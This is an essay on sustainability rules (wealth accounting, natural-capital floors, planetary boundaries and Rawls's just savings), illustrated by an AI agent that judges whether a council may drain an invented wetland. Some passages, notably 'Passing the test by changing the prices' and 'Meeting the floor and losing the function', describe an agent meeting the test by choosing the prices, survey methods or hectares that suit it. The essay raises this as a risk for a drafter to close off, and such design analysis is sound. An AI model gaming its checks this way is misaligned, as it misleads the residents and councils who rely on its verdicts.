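The World Bank's categories of renewable natural capital would be a poor guide to the invented wetland. They are farmland, forests, mangroves, marine fish and hydropower, and the Bank has not found a feasible way to value water separately. Because inland marshes have no category of their own, an agent relying on this list could value the wetland at nothing. Total wealth would then appear to rise if the council drained the wetland and turned it into farmland.

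### The wetland in the region's accounts

The council's accountants included the wetland, valued at 50, but left out human capital. That omission is harmless as long as no plan changes human capital.

| Plan | Produced capital | Wetland | Total wealth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 300 | 50 | 350 | Passes |
| Drain and invest | 360 | 0 | 360 | Passes |
| Drain and spend | 300 | 0 | 300 | Fails |

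"Drain and invest" follows Hartwick's rule, with a surplus of 10. "Drain and spend" uses up an asset without replacing it, so an agent with a veto would block it without forecasting anyone's income or choosing a discount rate. But the rule gives no reason to prefer "drain and invest" to "keep", because both pass. It would also allow generation 1 to invest 50 of the proceeds and consume the surplus 10, since total wealth would be exactly 350.

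The agent should repeat the test in each year's accounts after the vote, because roads need upkeep every year, though a marsh may need little. If the new roads lose 3% of their value a year and nobody repairs them, their value falls from 60 to 24 over 30 years, and the region's total wealth is then 324.

If the accountants price the wetland above 60, "drain and invest" fails too. At 70, for example, "keep" keeps wealth at 370, while "drain and invest" reduces it to 360. The agent's answer therefore depends on whether 50 is a sensible price.

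### Whose wants set the price

The price of 50 reflects only what present residents want. To protect people who live later, the agent should use a shadow price, which is the value of one more unit of a stock, judged by its effect on welfare.

The welfare figures from earlier sections give a rough shadow price for the whole wetland. If generations 2 and 3 had neither the wetland nor the investment, their total welfare would be 9.21. Investing 60 raises it to 9.94, so a welfare gain of 0.73 is worth 60 in produced capital. The table converts the wetland's contribution at that rate. The resulting value assumes that generation 2 can still drain the wetland if nobody wants it.

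| Will later people care about the wetland? | Welfare it adds | Worth in produced capital |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly | 1.39 | 114 |
| 50% chance | 0.82 | 68 |
| Certainly not | 0.26 | 21 |

At the council's odds, the wetland is worth 68, so "drain and invest" fails. The price of 50 would be right only if there were about a 31% chance that later people care. The wetland would be worth 57 at even odds if generation 2 could never drain it, and the plan would narrowly pass. Both verdicts match those from projecting welfare with and without generation 2's choice. The World Bank notes that changes in wealth are proportional to changes in welfare if the accounts include every asset at the right price. But setting the right price requires the welfare forecast that the rule seemed to avoid.

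In practice, accountants mostly use actual or estimated market prices. The World Bank acknowledges that its prices reflect market failures and warns against reading changes in its wealth estimates as changes in welfare. Accountants usually value a stock by multiplying the price of one unit by the number of units, which undervalues stocks that may disappear.

Suppose the accountants arrived at 50 because residents would pay 0.5 to save one hectare. If the price rose by 0.01 with every hectare drained, the last hectare would be worth about 1.5, and losing all 100 would cost about 100. Draining yields 0.6 a hectare, so an agent that updated the price as it went would allow about 10 hectares to be drained, while one that kept the price at 0.5 would allow the whole wetland to go. The World Bank suggests averaging the prices before and after a change, which in this example gives the correct total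 of 100.

Prices based on willingness to pay also depend on income. Randall remarks that ability to pay perhaps influences such measures more than it should. The elasticity of 1.3 implies that people who are 1% richer would pay roughly 0.8% more for ecosystem services. With the same tastes, a region twice as rich would price the wetland at about 85 instead of 50, so the rule would stop it from draining the wetland but would let the poorer region do so.

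Income differences between generations have the same effect. Under "drain and invest", generation 3 has an income of 160 and, if it shares present residents' tastes, would price the wetland at about 72. The plan passes at the price set by people with an income of 100 but fails at the price set by generation 3, which it makes richer. The World Bank's figures show a similar pattern for ecosystem services in general. Drupp and colleagues estimate that the value of these services is rising by about 2.2% a year relative to manufactured goods, as incomes grow and ecosystems shrink.

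The price also depends on the discount rate used to calculate it. A benefit of about 2 a year for a century has a present value of 50 at the World Bank's standard rate of 4%, but 88 at the 2% it tried for renewable natural capital. Using the lower rate for that capital reduced measured growth in the world's wealth per head between 1995 and 2020 from 21.4% to 17.7%.

### Comparing stocks instead of persons

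Weak sustainability avoids a difficulty in most discussions of harm to future people. The test compares total assets, here 350 and 300, so nobody has to work out who would have been born under another plan or whether their lives would have gone better. "Drain and spend" fails even if no one in generation 3 would have existed without it.

A strict defender of the person-affecting view can still ask why falling wealth matters if it makes nobody worse off. Nothing in the rule answers this, so the council needs a separate reason for adopting it, such as Parfit's principle Q or a duty to whoever lives in the region. The calculation also still depends on who the future people are, because each asset's shadow price depends on the tastes, incomes and number of the people who will use it.

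The number of future people also determines whether the agent should track total wealth or wealth per head. The two measures give the same result in the original case, where every generation is the same size. Suppose instead that houses on the drained land allow the population to grow by 10%. "Drain and invest" still raises total wealth to 360. But if wealth per head is 350 today, it falls to about 327, so the plan fails on that measure.

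The per-head test can err in the other direction. If "drain and spend" drove away a fifth of the residents, the remaining wealth of 300 would be 375 per head, and the plan would pass. Total and per-head wealth each have a fault, as the total and average rules for welfare do.

Randall notes that theorists often set the problem aside by assuming that productivity grows as fast as population. A drafter can't rely on that, so it is safer to require that wealth per head not fall, and to divide by everyone the beneficiary clause covers, including people a plan drives out. "Drain and spend" then fails at 300. Where a plan would add people, the agent should report both measures, because a council might reasonably accept slightly less wealth per head to make room for more families.

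### Passing the test by changing the prices

An agent that sets the prices can satisfy the rule without protecting anything. It can approve "drain and invest" by keeping the wetland's price at 60 or less through its choice of discount rate, survey method or residents to interview. It could also raise its estimate of the region's roads and machines by a sixth after the drainage, from 300 to 350, and then even "drain and spend" would pass.

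Human capital leaves even more room for optimistic estimates. The World Bank values it by workers' expected lifetime earnings, and in the Bank's accounts it makes up 60% of the world's wealth, while renewable natural capital makes up 6%. Raising the estimate of future earnings by 10% would therefore offset the loss of all the renewable natural capital in the accounts. As with projected welfare, the easiest way to improve the score is to make an optimistic forecast, in this case of wages.

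Using the same prices before and after a plan prevents this, because only a change in the physical stocks can then change the total. But fixed prices don't reflect growing scarcity, as in the example with 1,000 units of capital and 40 of nature. The World Bank's latest edition uses an index designed to deal with both problems. It measures the growth of each physical stock and weights it by that asset's average share of total wealth at the start and end of the period. A rise in the price of roads then doesn't increase the index by itself, although it affects the weights.

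An agent can't use this index unchanged for the wetland, because the index multiplies together the growth ratios of all the stocks, and the ratio for a stock that disappears is zero. If the council drained the whole wetland, the index would show that the region had lost all its wealth, roads included. The agent would need a separate calculation for total losses, such as valuing the loss at the average of the prices before and after.

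As with forecasts, someone other than the agent should set the prices before anyone proposes a plan. The price of the wetland should follow a published schedule that rises as the wetland shrinks. The agent should report the physical changes beside the totals, so that residents can see that 100 hectares of marsh have been replaced by roads worth 60. It should also state the price at which its answer would change. For "drain and invest" that price is 60, which corresponds to about a 42% chance that later people will care about the wetland.

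## Protecting natural stocks that cannot be replaced (strong sustainability)

The result of the wealth test depends on the wetland's price. Strong sustainability removes this dependence for certain natural stocks by requiring each generation to keep them above fixed levels, whatever it gains elsewhere.

To apply it, the drafter lists the stocks and gives each one a floor. If *S*<sub>*i,t*</sub> is the amount of stock *i* that remains in generation *t*, and *F*<sub>*i*</sub> is its floor, a plan passes only if

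*S*<sub>*i,t*</sub> ≥ *F*<sub>*i*</sub> for every stock *i* and every generation *t*.

Under strong sustainability, a surplus of one natural stock can't make up for a shortage of another, and produced capital doesn't count at all. This rule is enough for an agent with a veto, but not for one that votes.

### Choosing the stocks

A rule that no natural stock may fall below its present level would forbid people to burn any oil. Randall notes that even the economist Herman Daly, a leading advocate of strong sustainability, agreed that this would be "absurdly strong". Most versions of strong sustainability protect only critical natural capital, the natural stocks that perform functions people need and cannot get in another way.

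Randall gives three grounds for treating a stock as special. Producers may have no substitute for it, people may value it as unique, or it may be at risk of a collapse that would do far more harm than people gain by using it. The same stock can be critical for one function and not for another. A treatment plant can clean water as a wetland does, and residents who need reeds can buy them elsewhere. Flood protection is harder to replace. If the invented region has no site for a reservoir, and embankments would only push the water into the next town, the wetland is critical for flood protection even if nobody values its herons.

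### Setting the floor

The council first has to decide what the wetland must do, for instance hold back the worst flood expected in a century. Engineers then estimate that such a flood would bring 800,000 cubic metres more water than the river can carry. If each hectare of wetland can hold an extra metre of water, it stores 10,000 cubic metres, so the region needs 80 hectares.

Draining the whole wetland fails this test, even if the council invests a hundred times the proceeds. Draining 15 hectares leaves 85 and passes. But if the wetland can take only 90 centimetres of extra water, the region needs about 89 hectares. A careful council would then set the floor at 90, and draining 15 hectares would fail. The council's choice of which flood to protect against matters as much as the engineers' measurements, because protecting against a smaller flood of 600,000 cubic metres would need only 60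 hectares.

In the 1950s, the economist Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a floor of this kind, the safe minimum standard of conservation, for renewable resources that cannot recover once they fall too low. The economist Richard Bishop later argued that society should keep to the standard unless the cost is unacceptably high. A drafter who includes this exception has to say what cost is unacceptable, or the agent will decide for itself.

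A floor must also hold in bad years. Suppose a drought shrinks the wetland by a tenth. If the council has kept all 100 hectares, 90 remain, but if it has drained 15, only 76.5 remain, which is below the 80-hectare floor. The mathematician Luc Doyen, in the University of Lüneburg's *Conceptualizing Sustainability under Uncertainty*, a set of abstracts for a 2008 workshop, describes a suitable method called viable control. Planners use it to find decisions that keep every stock within its bounds, rather than to find the best plan. When the future is uncertain, they can require the stocks to stay within bounds with a stated probability. If each later generation has a 10% chance of such a drought, draining 15 hectares brings a 19% chance of breaking the floor in generation 2 or 3. The council must decide how much risk to accept, as it does under Krysiak and Krysiak's limit on the chance of regret.

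In the same collection, Krysiak proposes holding a generation responsible for how much its actions change the odds for later people. Nobody is responsible for a drought, but a council that had drained 15 hectares would be responsible for the breach, because 90 hectares would have survived without the draining.

### Keeping the amount, the function or the value

"Keep up natural capital" can mean keeping the physical amount of each stock, the function it performs, or the total value of all natural stocks. The table applies each meaning to four plans, using the council's price of 0.5 a hectare and a flood floor of 80 hectares. It assumes that the council buys new woodland at its accounting value.

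| Plan | Amount: 100 hectares of wetland | Function: flood protection | Value: natural stocks worth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain 15 hectares and build roads | Fails | Passes | Fails (42.5) |
| Drain 15 hectares and plant woodland worth 9 | Fails | Passes | Passes (51.5) |
| Drain 50 hectares and plant woodland worth 30 | Fails | Fails | Passes (55) |
| Drain nothing, but build an embankment between the river and the wetland | Passes | Fails | Passes (50) |

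Keeping the value lets woodland replace a marsh, so it brings back the pricing problems of weak sustainability within nature. Keeping the amount protects undiscovered functions, but it also forbids harmless changes and, as the last row shows, can miss a disaster. Keeping the function comes closest to what later people need, but it is the hardest to measure.

### Planetary boundaries

The best-known list of floors and ceilings is the nine planetary boundaries, which are limits on human disturbance of processes that keep the planet stable. The climate scientist Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed them in 2009, and researchers revised them in 2015 and 2023. *Planetary Health Check 2025* (Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the boundaries are set. The reference point is the Holocene, the fairly stable period of about 11,700 years in which people developed farming and cities.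 For each process, researchers choose one or two measurable variables. They place the boundary by considering how far the variable has moved from its Holocene range, what models of the Earth predict, and where a small further change might set off a large and often irreversible one. They also mark a second line, beyond which the risk is high.

The council could copy the two lines, setting a boundary at 90 hectares and a high-risk line at 80. Draining 15 hectares would then put the region between them, which represents the engineers' doubts better than a single floor does.

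The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) concludes that people have crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that four of the seven are in the high-risk zone: climate change, biosphere integrity, nutrient flows and novel entities (mainly synthetic chemicals and plastics). The table shows one measure for each process, with limits from Sakschewski and colleagues and readings from Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026), an online companion to the *Planetary Health Check*.

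| Process | Measure | Boundary | High-risk line | 2026 reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide, parts per million | 350 | 450 | 426 |
| Biosphere integrity | Plant growth that people take or prevent, as a share of the preindustrial total | 10% | 20% | 21% |
| Land use | Share of original forest still standing | 75% | 54% | 64% |
| Freshwater | Share of land with disturbed rivers and streams | 12.9% | 50% | 22.6% |
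| Nutrient flows | Nitrogen fixed for farming, million tonnes a year | 62 | 82 | 165 |
| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation (lower values make shells harder to build) | 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.85 |
| Novel entities | Share of synthetic chemicals released without adequate testing | 0% | none | over the boundary |
| Aerosols | Difference in haze between the hemispheres | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Ozone layer | Average thickness, Dobson units | 277 | 263 | 286 |

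Climate change counts as high-risk because of its second measure, the extra heat that human activity traps. This is 3.1 watts per square metre, above the high-risk line of 1.5.

An agent that enforced these limits would be vulnerable to revisions in the data. The ocean boundary is 80% of the estimated preindustrial level. In 2025 researchers raised that estimate to 3.57, which moved the boundary to 2.86 and put the ocean, at 2.84, below it for the first time. If the estimate had been less than 1% lower, the ocean would still have been within the boundary. Between the 2025 and 2026 figures, the forest reading rose from 59% to 64%, and the share of plant growth that people take fell from 30% to 21%. Forests don't regrow that fast, so the changes probably reflect new data or methods more than recovery.

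Other critics doubt that global thresholds exist for every process. The ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm argued in 2018 that a safe operating space for biodiversity is a vague idea that encourages harmful policies. A government could, for example, treat every loss short of the limit as acceptable. Global measures can also miss local harm. The aerosol measure is within its boundary, but Sakschewski and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully capture the health risks in heavily polluted regions.

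The list of planetary boundaries would be of little direct use to the council's agent. No global measure would visibly change if the region drained 100 hectares, so an agent that checked only these boundaries would never object. An agent that blocked any plan under which a boundary stays crossed would block everything, including doing nothing, because people have already crossed seven. Sakschewski and colleagues present the framework as a complement to local tools, and the council still needs its own floor. The mandate should also say what the agent does when a stock is already below its floor. A sensible rule is to block plans that increase the shortfall and favour those that reduce it.

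### What a floor assumes about later people

Setting a floor on a natural stock requires much less knowledge of future people's tastes than setting a price on it does. Generation 3 might love herons, ignore them or hate the mosquitoes, but in each case it is better off if its houses don't flood. In the Lüneburg collection, the economist Richard Howarth defends conserving stocks on similar grounds. He argues that when nobody can say with confidence what depletion will cost, keeping the stock is a secure way to protect later people's opportunities.

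The floor assumes that later people will need the function. If generation 3 moves uphill, or finds a cheaper way to control the river, the 80 hectares protect nobody. Suppose generation 2 values the wetland only as flood protection. Without a floor, it could drain everything and raise generation 3's income to 130. With the floor, it can drain only 20 hectares, and generation 3 gets 106. In that case, the floor is worth having only if losing the flood protection would cost generation 3 more than 24, or about 18% of its income without the floor. Anyone defending the floor is committed to something like this figure, even though setting the floor did not require naming it.

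The floor also limits the freedom that made waiting valuable. If generation 2 can drain as much as it likes, keeping the wetland now has an expected welfare of 10.03, before counting floods. A permanent floor of 80 hectares lowers this to 9.93, slightly below the 9.94 for draining and investing at once. The case for the floor therefore depends on flood protection, because uncertainty about tastes isn't enough to justify it.

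### Objections and replies

Present people choose which stocks to protect, and later people may disagree with the list. Randall, drawing on the philosopher Brian Barry, warns that floors reduce welfare if later generations have a different view of what is unique and valuable, or if substitutes are easier to find than present people feared. He adds that there is no generally accepted rule for deciding which stocks to include. One reply is that a later council can repeal a floor much more easily than it can bring back a marsh, though this reply is weaker for long lists because of the investment they prevent.

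Randall suggests deciding whether a threat justifies a strict safety rule by asking how good the evidence is, how bad the worst case is, and how well the best remedy would work. He also argues that the need for such rules falls as an economy grows larger and more diverse, because people can replace what they lose by buying it elsewhere. That reasoning applies to the wetland's reeds and perhaps to its birdwatching, but not to its flood storage, which nobody can import.

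Floors can also conflict. Suppose that in a dry year the river supplies 100 units of water, 80 hectares of wetland need 60 units, and the town needs 50. No plan meets both floors, so a veto agent would block every plan and leave the outcome to chance. The drafter should therefore rank the floors in advance. If drinking water ranks first, the town gets its 50 units, and the other 50 keep about 67 hectares wet. Doyen's method helps because it tests beforehand whether any series of decisions can satisfy all the constraints. In Randall's view, a generation struggling to survive may pass on less if it makes a good-faith effort, and luckier generations should then pass on more.

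A harder objection is that the floor ignores who bears the loss. It stops the council from draining 80 hectares, so the council gives up proceeds of 48. Suppose the land would have gone to poor families who have no farms, while keeping it undrained protects people in a richer town downstream. The agent gives the same answer however hungry the families are. Randall makes the same criticism of strict safety rules, which can keep people in a poverty trap when safe use of a resource barely feeds them. He points out that many of the areas richest in nature and many of the poorest people are in the tropics.

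His answer is to compensate those who bear the burden. Compensating people for lost income is easiest, for lost autonomy harder, and for the relocation of whole communities harder still. Existing schemes that pay people to protect ecosystems have had limited success, partly because the payments are often too small. In the wetland case, the downstream town could pay the families. The agent won't ask for this on its own, because its beneficiaries are people born after the vote, so the council has to attach the payment to the floor and have the agent report who bears the burden.

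Some of the disagreement is about ethics rather than evidence. *Environmental sustainability is not worth pursuing unless it is achieved for ethical reasons* compares four approaches under uncertainty about tastes and technology, and finds that sustainability is worth pursuing on an egalitarian view but not on a utilitarian one. This offers limited support for floors, because the paper's version of strong sustainability assumes the greatest possible aversion to unequal resources between generations.

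### Combining floors with total wealth

Randall favours an intermediate rule, which he calls WS-plus. Each generation must keep total wealth from falling and also pass on adequate stocks of a few critical natural resources. The table applies this rule using the council's prices, which put the region's initial total wealth at 350.

| Plan | Total wealth | Wetland left | WS-plus with a floor of 80 |
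|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 350 | 100 hectares | Passes |
| Drain everything and invest | 360 | 0 hectares | Fails on the floor |
| Drain 15 hectares and spend the proceeds | 342.5 | 85 hectares | Fails on wealth |
| Drain 15 hectares and invest the proceeds | 351.5 | 85 hectares | Passes |

The floor and the wealth test each cover a weakness in the other. A floor alone would let the present generation consume everything it doesn't protect, including the 20 hectares above it. A wealth test alone depends entirely on prices, but with a floor in place, a wrong price can lead to the loss of at most 20 hectares. Whether those 20 hectares can be drained still depends on prices. At a shadow price of 0.68 a hectare, in line with the earlier estimate of 68 for the whole wetland, draining 15 hectares and investing the proceeds fails too.

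WS-plus seems the best of the sustainability rules for an agent with a veto, as long as the list of protected stocks stays short. Adding stocks makes the rule more like full strong sustainability, with the same drawbacks and risk of conflict.

### When the plan changes who is born

Draining the whole stock breaks the floor no matter who is born afterwards. As with total wealth, though, the council needs a separate reason to care whether the floor is broken. It could rely on Parfit's principle Q, a duty to whoever lives in the region, or the threshold account of harm, which fits floors well because both set a minimum level.

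Some people defend minimum levels of natural stocks for nature's own sake. This avoids the non-identity problem because the duty is not owed to future people. But an agent acting on that reason would represent nature rather than future people, and it might preserve a wetland even if doing so made every later resident worse off.

Only some floors depend on population size. The amount of drinking water needed depends on how many people there are, but the area needed to hold a flood does not. If the population grows by 10%, a floor of 50 units of water has to rise to 55, so the drafter should set that floor per person.

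### Meeting the floor and losing the function

An agent that maximizes income subject to a floor on a natural stock will run the stock down to that floor. Suppose the floor is 80 hectares and the agent's estimates of the remaining area are typically wrong by 5 hectares. If it proposes to leave exactly 80, there is an even chance that fewer than 80 will remain. Requiring an estimate of at least 88 cuts that chance to about 5%.

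The agent can also choose which hectares to give up. If deep ground sells for more, it might drain the deepest 20 hectares and keep 80 that can take only 70 centimetres of extra water. The plan would meet the floor in the survey, but the wetland would hold only 560,000 of the 800,000 cubic metres that the flood brings. The embankment in the earlier table removes the protection completely without changing the area. Silt could do the same over several decades, and the agent would have no reason to pay for dredging.

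The planetary boundary for land use has a similar gap, because it measures only the area of forest. Sakschewski and colleagues recommend adding measures of forest quality, connectivity, degradation and fragmentation. For the wetland, the floor should be a volume of floodwater, with a minimum area as a backstop. Engineers who don't answer to the agent should survey the wetland's depth and its connection to the river every few years, and compare the water it holds in ordinary floods with their model's predictions. They can't test the model against the worst flood in a century until that flood happens, so its predictions for extreme floods need their own margin of safety.

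## Saving a fair amount for later generations (the just-savings principle)

Requirements to maintain total wealth and physical floors limit what a generation may run down, but they don't settle whether a poor generation must pass on more than it inherited, or how much it can be asked to give up. An agent that adds up only later people's welfare sets no limit on that sacrifice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls tried to set a fair amount with his just-savings principle, which requires each generation to pass on enough to establish and keep just institutions, and no more.

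### A schedule with two stages

Rawls never specified how much each generation should save. Picchio (2024) explains in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* that the principle amounts to a savings schedule, which sets the share of output a society should save at each level of wealth. During the accumulation stage, a society must add to its capital while it builds just institutions. It saves a small share while it is poor and a larger one as it gets richer, because saving is then less of a burden. Once just institutions are secure, the maintenance stage begins and the required net saving falls to zero. For example, a hypothetical schedule might require 2% of an income of 20, 10% of an income of 60, and nothing beyond upkeep from an income of 100 onwards.

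The purpose of saving is therefore justice, and Rawls denied that a just society has to be rich. Like the philosopher John Stuart Mill, he was willing to accept an economy that stops growing. He ranked basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity above just savings, so a government can't force people into productive jobs to meet the savings schedule. Just savings in turn comes before the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, so a government can't skip the required saving to raise the incomes of today's poor.

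### Why a poor first generation would save nothing

The difference principle on its own would forbid a poor first generation from saving. Later generations inherit what earlier ones save, so the first generation is usually the poorest, and anything it saves makes the worst off even worse off. Later generations cannot compensate it for this loss, whereas the better off can compensate the worse off within a single generation.

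Picchio illustrates this with invented levels of income.

| Savings rule | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rawls's two stages | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Saving that never stops | 1 | 3 | 4 | more than 5 |

The maximin rule picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Here it picks no saving, because the poorest generation then has 2 instead of 1. Rawls found it unacceptable that everyone would stay at 2 forever when a sacrifice of 1 by the first generation would have started a rise to 5.

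Kenneth Arrow (1973), in *Rawls's Theory of Justice*, found that maximin most likely requires zero saving if population and technology stay the same. If the population grows, the society has to equip the extra people with capital, so its savings rate should equal the rate of population growth times the ratio of capital to yearly income. With growth of 1% a year and capital worth four years' income, that is 4%. If technology improves, later generations will be richer anyway, and maximin requires the first generation to run capital down. Solow applied the same rule in his work on constant consumption. According to Simmons (1975), in *Intertemporal Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, Solow looked for the highest consumption that a society could sustain under different assumptions about population, technology and exhaustible resources.

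The wetland case shows the result Arrow described. Suppose the council can drain the wetland, spend part of the 60 and invest the rest, and that incomes change in proportion to the split. If the council spends 18, generations 1 and 2 each have 118 and generation 3 has 136. No other split leaves the poorest generation better off. But the region's total wealth falls from 350 to 342, and the calculation leaves out any value the wetland has to later people. An agent told to make the worst-off generation as well off as possible would recommend this plan, even though its job is to protect generations 2 and 3.

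*Theories of intergenerational justice* (Gosseries, 2008) gives a Rawlsian reason for making the first generation save despite the sacrifice. Basic liberties take priority over the incomes of the worst off, and a society may need some affluence before it can sustain institutions that protect those liberties. On this account, the duty to accumulate ends once a society can sustain them, because extra wealth no longer serves the purpose that justified the sacrifice.

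Steven Wall's *Just Savings and the Difference Principle* (2017) offers a different defence. Wall thinks Rawls's just-savings and difference principles fit together only if both rest on giving extra weight to the worse off. That weighting allows a large gain for richer people to outweigh a small loss for poorer ones. Picchio disagrees because Rawls based the difference principle on reciprocity.

### From family feeling to a rule for everyone

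Rawls tests principles by imagining people who choose the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it, including their class and talents. He calls this situation the original position and the people in it the parties. The parties all belong to the same generation, but they don't know which one. Earlier generations have already saved or failed to save, and nothing the parties agree on can change that. If they care only about themselves, they will therefore save nothing.

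In 1971, Rawls solved this by assuming that the parties represent family lines and care about their descendants. Jane English objected that this builds the answer into the premises. Arrow asked why the parties should have family feelings but not national or tribal ones, or envy. He added that if concern for children were the only reason to save, only parents should pay taxes for schools. If people care more about themselves than about their children, the assumption has much the same effect as discounting later people's welfare.

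Arrow and Partha Dasgupta each worked out what maximin would recommend to such families, with odd results. Suga and Udagawa report in *Characterization of the Maximin Choice Function in a Simple Dynamic Economy* that consumption follows a sawtooth path in Arrow's model and that Dasgupta found the plan inconsistent over time.

An invented example shows how both can happen. A society owns capital of 20, which earns 10 per generation. Each generation's welfare is its own consumption plus 0.8 times its children's.

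1. If every generation consumes 10, each has a welfare of 18.
2. If generation 1 consumes 8 and saves 2, generation 2 can consume 13 and still leave capital of 20. Generation 3 then saves again, and so on.
3. The generations that save have a welfare of 18.4, and those that spend have 19.4. The lowest welfare has risen, so maximin prefers this alternation to steady consumption.
4. When generation 2 applies the same rule from its own date, it rejects the plan. By permanently saving 1 of its 13, it raises every later generation's consumption by 0.5, and the lowest welfare from then on rises from 18.4 to 18.8.

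An agent that recalculated such a plan in each generation would keep abandoning it, so residents could not rely on its promises. HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice*, an online guide to economic thought, credits Guillermo Calvo with showing in 1978 that a standard growth model can produce a plan that later generations would not abandon, provided people care about their children's whole welfare, including the children's concern for their own descendants. Dasgupta also looked for savings rates that no generation would want to change, given the rates the others chose. Simmons notes that these rates may be inefficient, and that they fall to zero if nobody cares about descendants.

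In later work, Rawls dropped the family assumption. The parties must agree on a savings schedule that they would want all earlier generations to have followed, and then follow it themselves. Gosseries compares rules for intergenerational justice to notices in an unstaffed mountain hut. "Leave the hut as clean as you found it" resembles a rule that wealth must not fall. "Leave it as clean as you would have liked to find it" is closer to Rawls's later rule, and it can require a visitor who finds a filthy hut to leave it cleaner.

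The later rule still has trouble with the first generation, which has to save even though no one saved for it. The parties might belong to that generation, so selfish parties could still refuse to save. Picchio replies that they would gamble and agree to save, because they can't estimate the odds of being first, the required saving is small, and the possible gain is large. He concludes that they would use maximax, which picks the option with the best possible outcome.

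Picchio discusses the problem that maximax seems to favour a schedule that holds every generation at an income of 1 except the last, which becomes immensely rich. He excludes this by arguing that the parties can't imagine being the last generation, since nobody knows when a society will end. That may be a fair point about the original position, but it would not protect people from an AI agent with a fixed time span, because the agent's calculation does have a last generation. A drafter should give the agent the savings schedule itself, not the maximax rule that is supposed to justify it.

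### Whether to go on saving once institutions are secure

Maximax also leads Picchio to reject Rawls's maintenance stage. He argues that the parties would prefer a rule under which later generations keep getting richer, so some net saving must continue at every level of wealth. He acknowledges that this could become burdensome because each extra unit of capital adds less output, and he would allow very rich societies to save very little.

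Gaspart and Gosseries (2007) take the opposite view in *Are generational savings unjust?*. They argue that in the maintenance stage, saving is in principle as unfair as running wealth down. A generation with a surplus could give it to its own worst-off members. Passing it on to later people, who would already be as well off, leaves the poorest people across all generations poorer than they need to be. Gosseries admits that this conclusion seems strange when we think of parents who make sacrifices for their children.

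The argument has exceptions. If a generation could foresee an earthquake that would hit only its successors, it would have to save enough to compensate them. The same reasoning would cover floods that a drained wetland no longer absorbs. The argument also weakens when investment is very productive. If giving up 1 unit today adds 5 units to a later income, a rule that forbids the saving protects a poor person now but blocks a much larger gain for someone who may be only slightly better off. In such cases, Wall's idea of giving the worse off extra weight but not absolute priority seems more reasonable than maximin.

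The council's wealth accounts supply the figures for the wetland. Net saving is the change in total wealth, with the wetland priced at 50.

| Plan | Net saving | Accumulation stage | Maintenance stage, Rawls | Maintenance stage, Picchio | Maintenance stage, Gaspart and Gosseries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Drain and invest | +10 | Passes if the schedule requires 10 or less | Passes | Passes | Fails |
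| Drain and spend | −50 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Under Gaspart and Gosseries's argument, the council could repair "drain and invest" by investing 50 and giving the other 10 to the region's poorest residents.

These verdicts depend on the price of the wetland as much as the wealth test did. At the earlier estimate of 68, which reflects what later people may want, "drain and invest" has a net saving of −8 and fails at both stages. Simmons avoids adding up prices by requiring each generation to leave the next one able to produce as much as it could itself. Under this rule, the council could drain the wetland, spend 45 of the proceeds and invest 15, because generations 2 and 3 would still have incomes of 100. But because the wetland adds nothing to income, the rule gives it no value.

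Whether "drain and spend" fails in the maintenance stage also depends on how the drafter reads Rawls. Gosseries reads the duty as passing on at least as much capital as the generation inherited. Picchio takes Rawls to require only a sufficient level of wealth. On Picchio's reading, if just institutions in the region need total wealth of only 280, a council that cuts it from 350 to 300 has met its duty. The mandate should therefore explicitly forbid any fall in wealth. Otherwise the agent has to estimate the minimum that institutions need, and a low estimate would let generation 1 spend down to it.

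### Turning the principle into a spending rule

A trustee also needs to know how much people may spend in a given year. In 1974 the economist James Tobin argued that university trustees, as guardians of later students against the claims of present ones, should spend only as much as the endowment could keep providing forever. A fund of 1,000 that earns 3% a year after inflation can pay out 30 a year and still be worth 1,000.

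Norway applies the same idea to its oil. The state puts its net petroleum revenue into a fund that invests abroad. Under a 2001 fiscal rule, governments may spend only the fund's expected real return on average, though they can spend more in a recession. In 2017 the government lowered its estimate of that return from 4% to 3%. For a fund of 1,000, that cut the average yearly spending limit from 40 to 30.

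Yale University uses a formula that smooths these payments. One version adds 80% of last year's spending, adjusted for inflation, to 20% of the spending rate applied to the fund's current value. If a market crash cuts the fund from 1,000 to 800, a plain 3% rule cuts spending from 30 to 24 at once, while the smoothed rule cuts it to 28.8 in the first year. This protects present people from sudden cuts, but later people bear more of the loss if the market doesn't recover.

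For the maintenance stage, spending the real return is a good yearly version of Rawls's principle. In the accumulation stage, people should spend less. If a fund of 1,000 returns 30 and people spend 20, the fund grows by 1% a year. If the population were also growing by 1% a year, spending 20 would keep the fund constant per head.

An error in the expected return can harm either later generations or today's poor. If each generation follows the 3% rule but the fund earns 2%, it will shrink from 1,000 to about 740 after 30 years. If it earns 5%, it will grow to about 1,810, which benefits later people but is unjust to today's poor if Gaspart and Gosseries are right. As with forecasts and prices, someone other than the agent should set the rate.

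If the council drained the wetland and put the 60 in such a fund, it could spend 1.8 a year. Alternatively, with the wetland priced at 50, it could spend 10 at once, keep 50 in the fund and take 1.5 a year without reducing the region's wealth. The spending rule protects only the fund. A council could follow it while borrowing against the town hall or letting the roads decay, so the agent still has to check total wealth. It also has to check any floor on the wetland, because Rawls's principle deals with capital and, as Picchio notes, largely leaves aside the conservation of natural resources.

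### Whether primary goods are enough

Rawls measures how well off people are by primary goods, which are things people want whatever else they want, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. This measure seems well suited to an agent that doesn't know later people's tastes. Arrow gives the example of one person who is happy with water and soy flour and another who is desperate without rare wine and plovers' eggs. Rawls counts them as equally well off if they have the same income.

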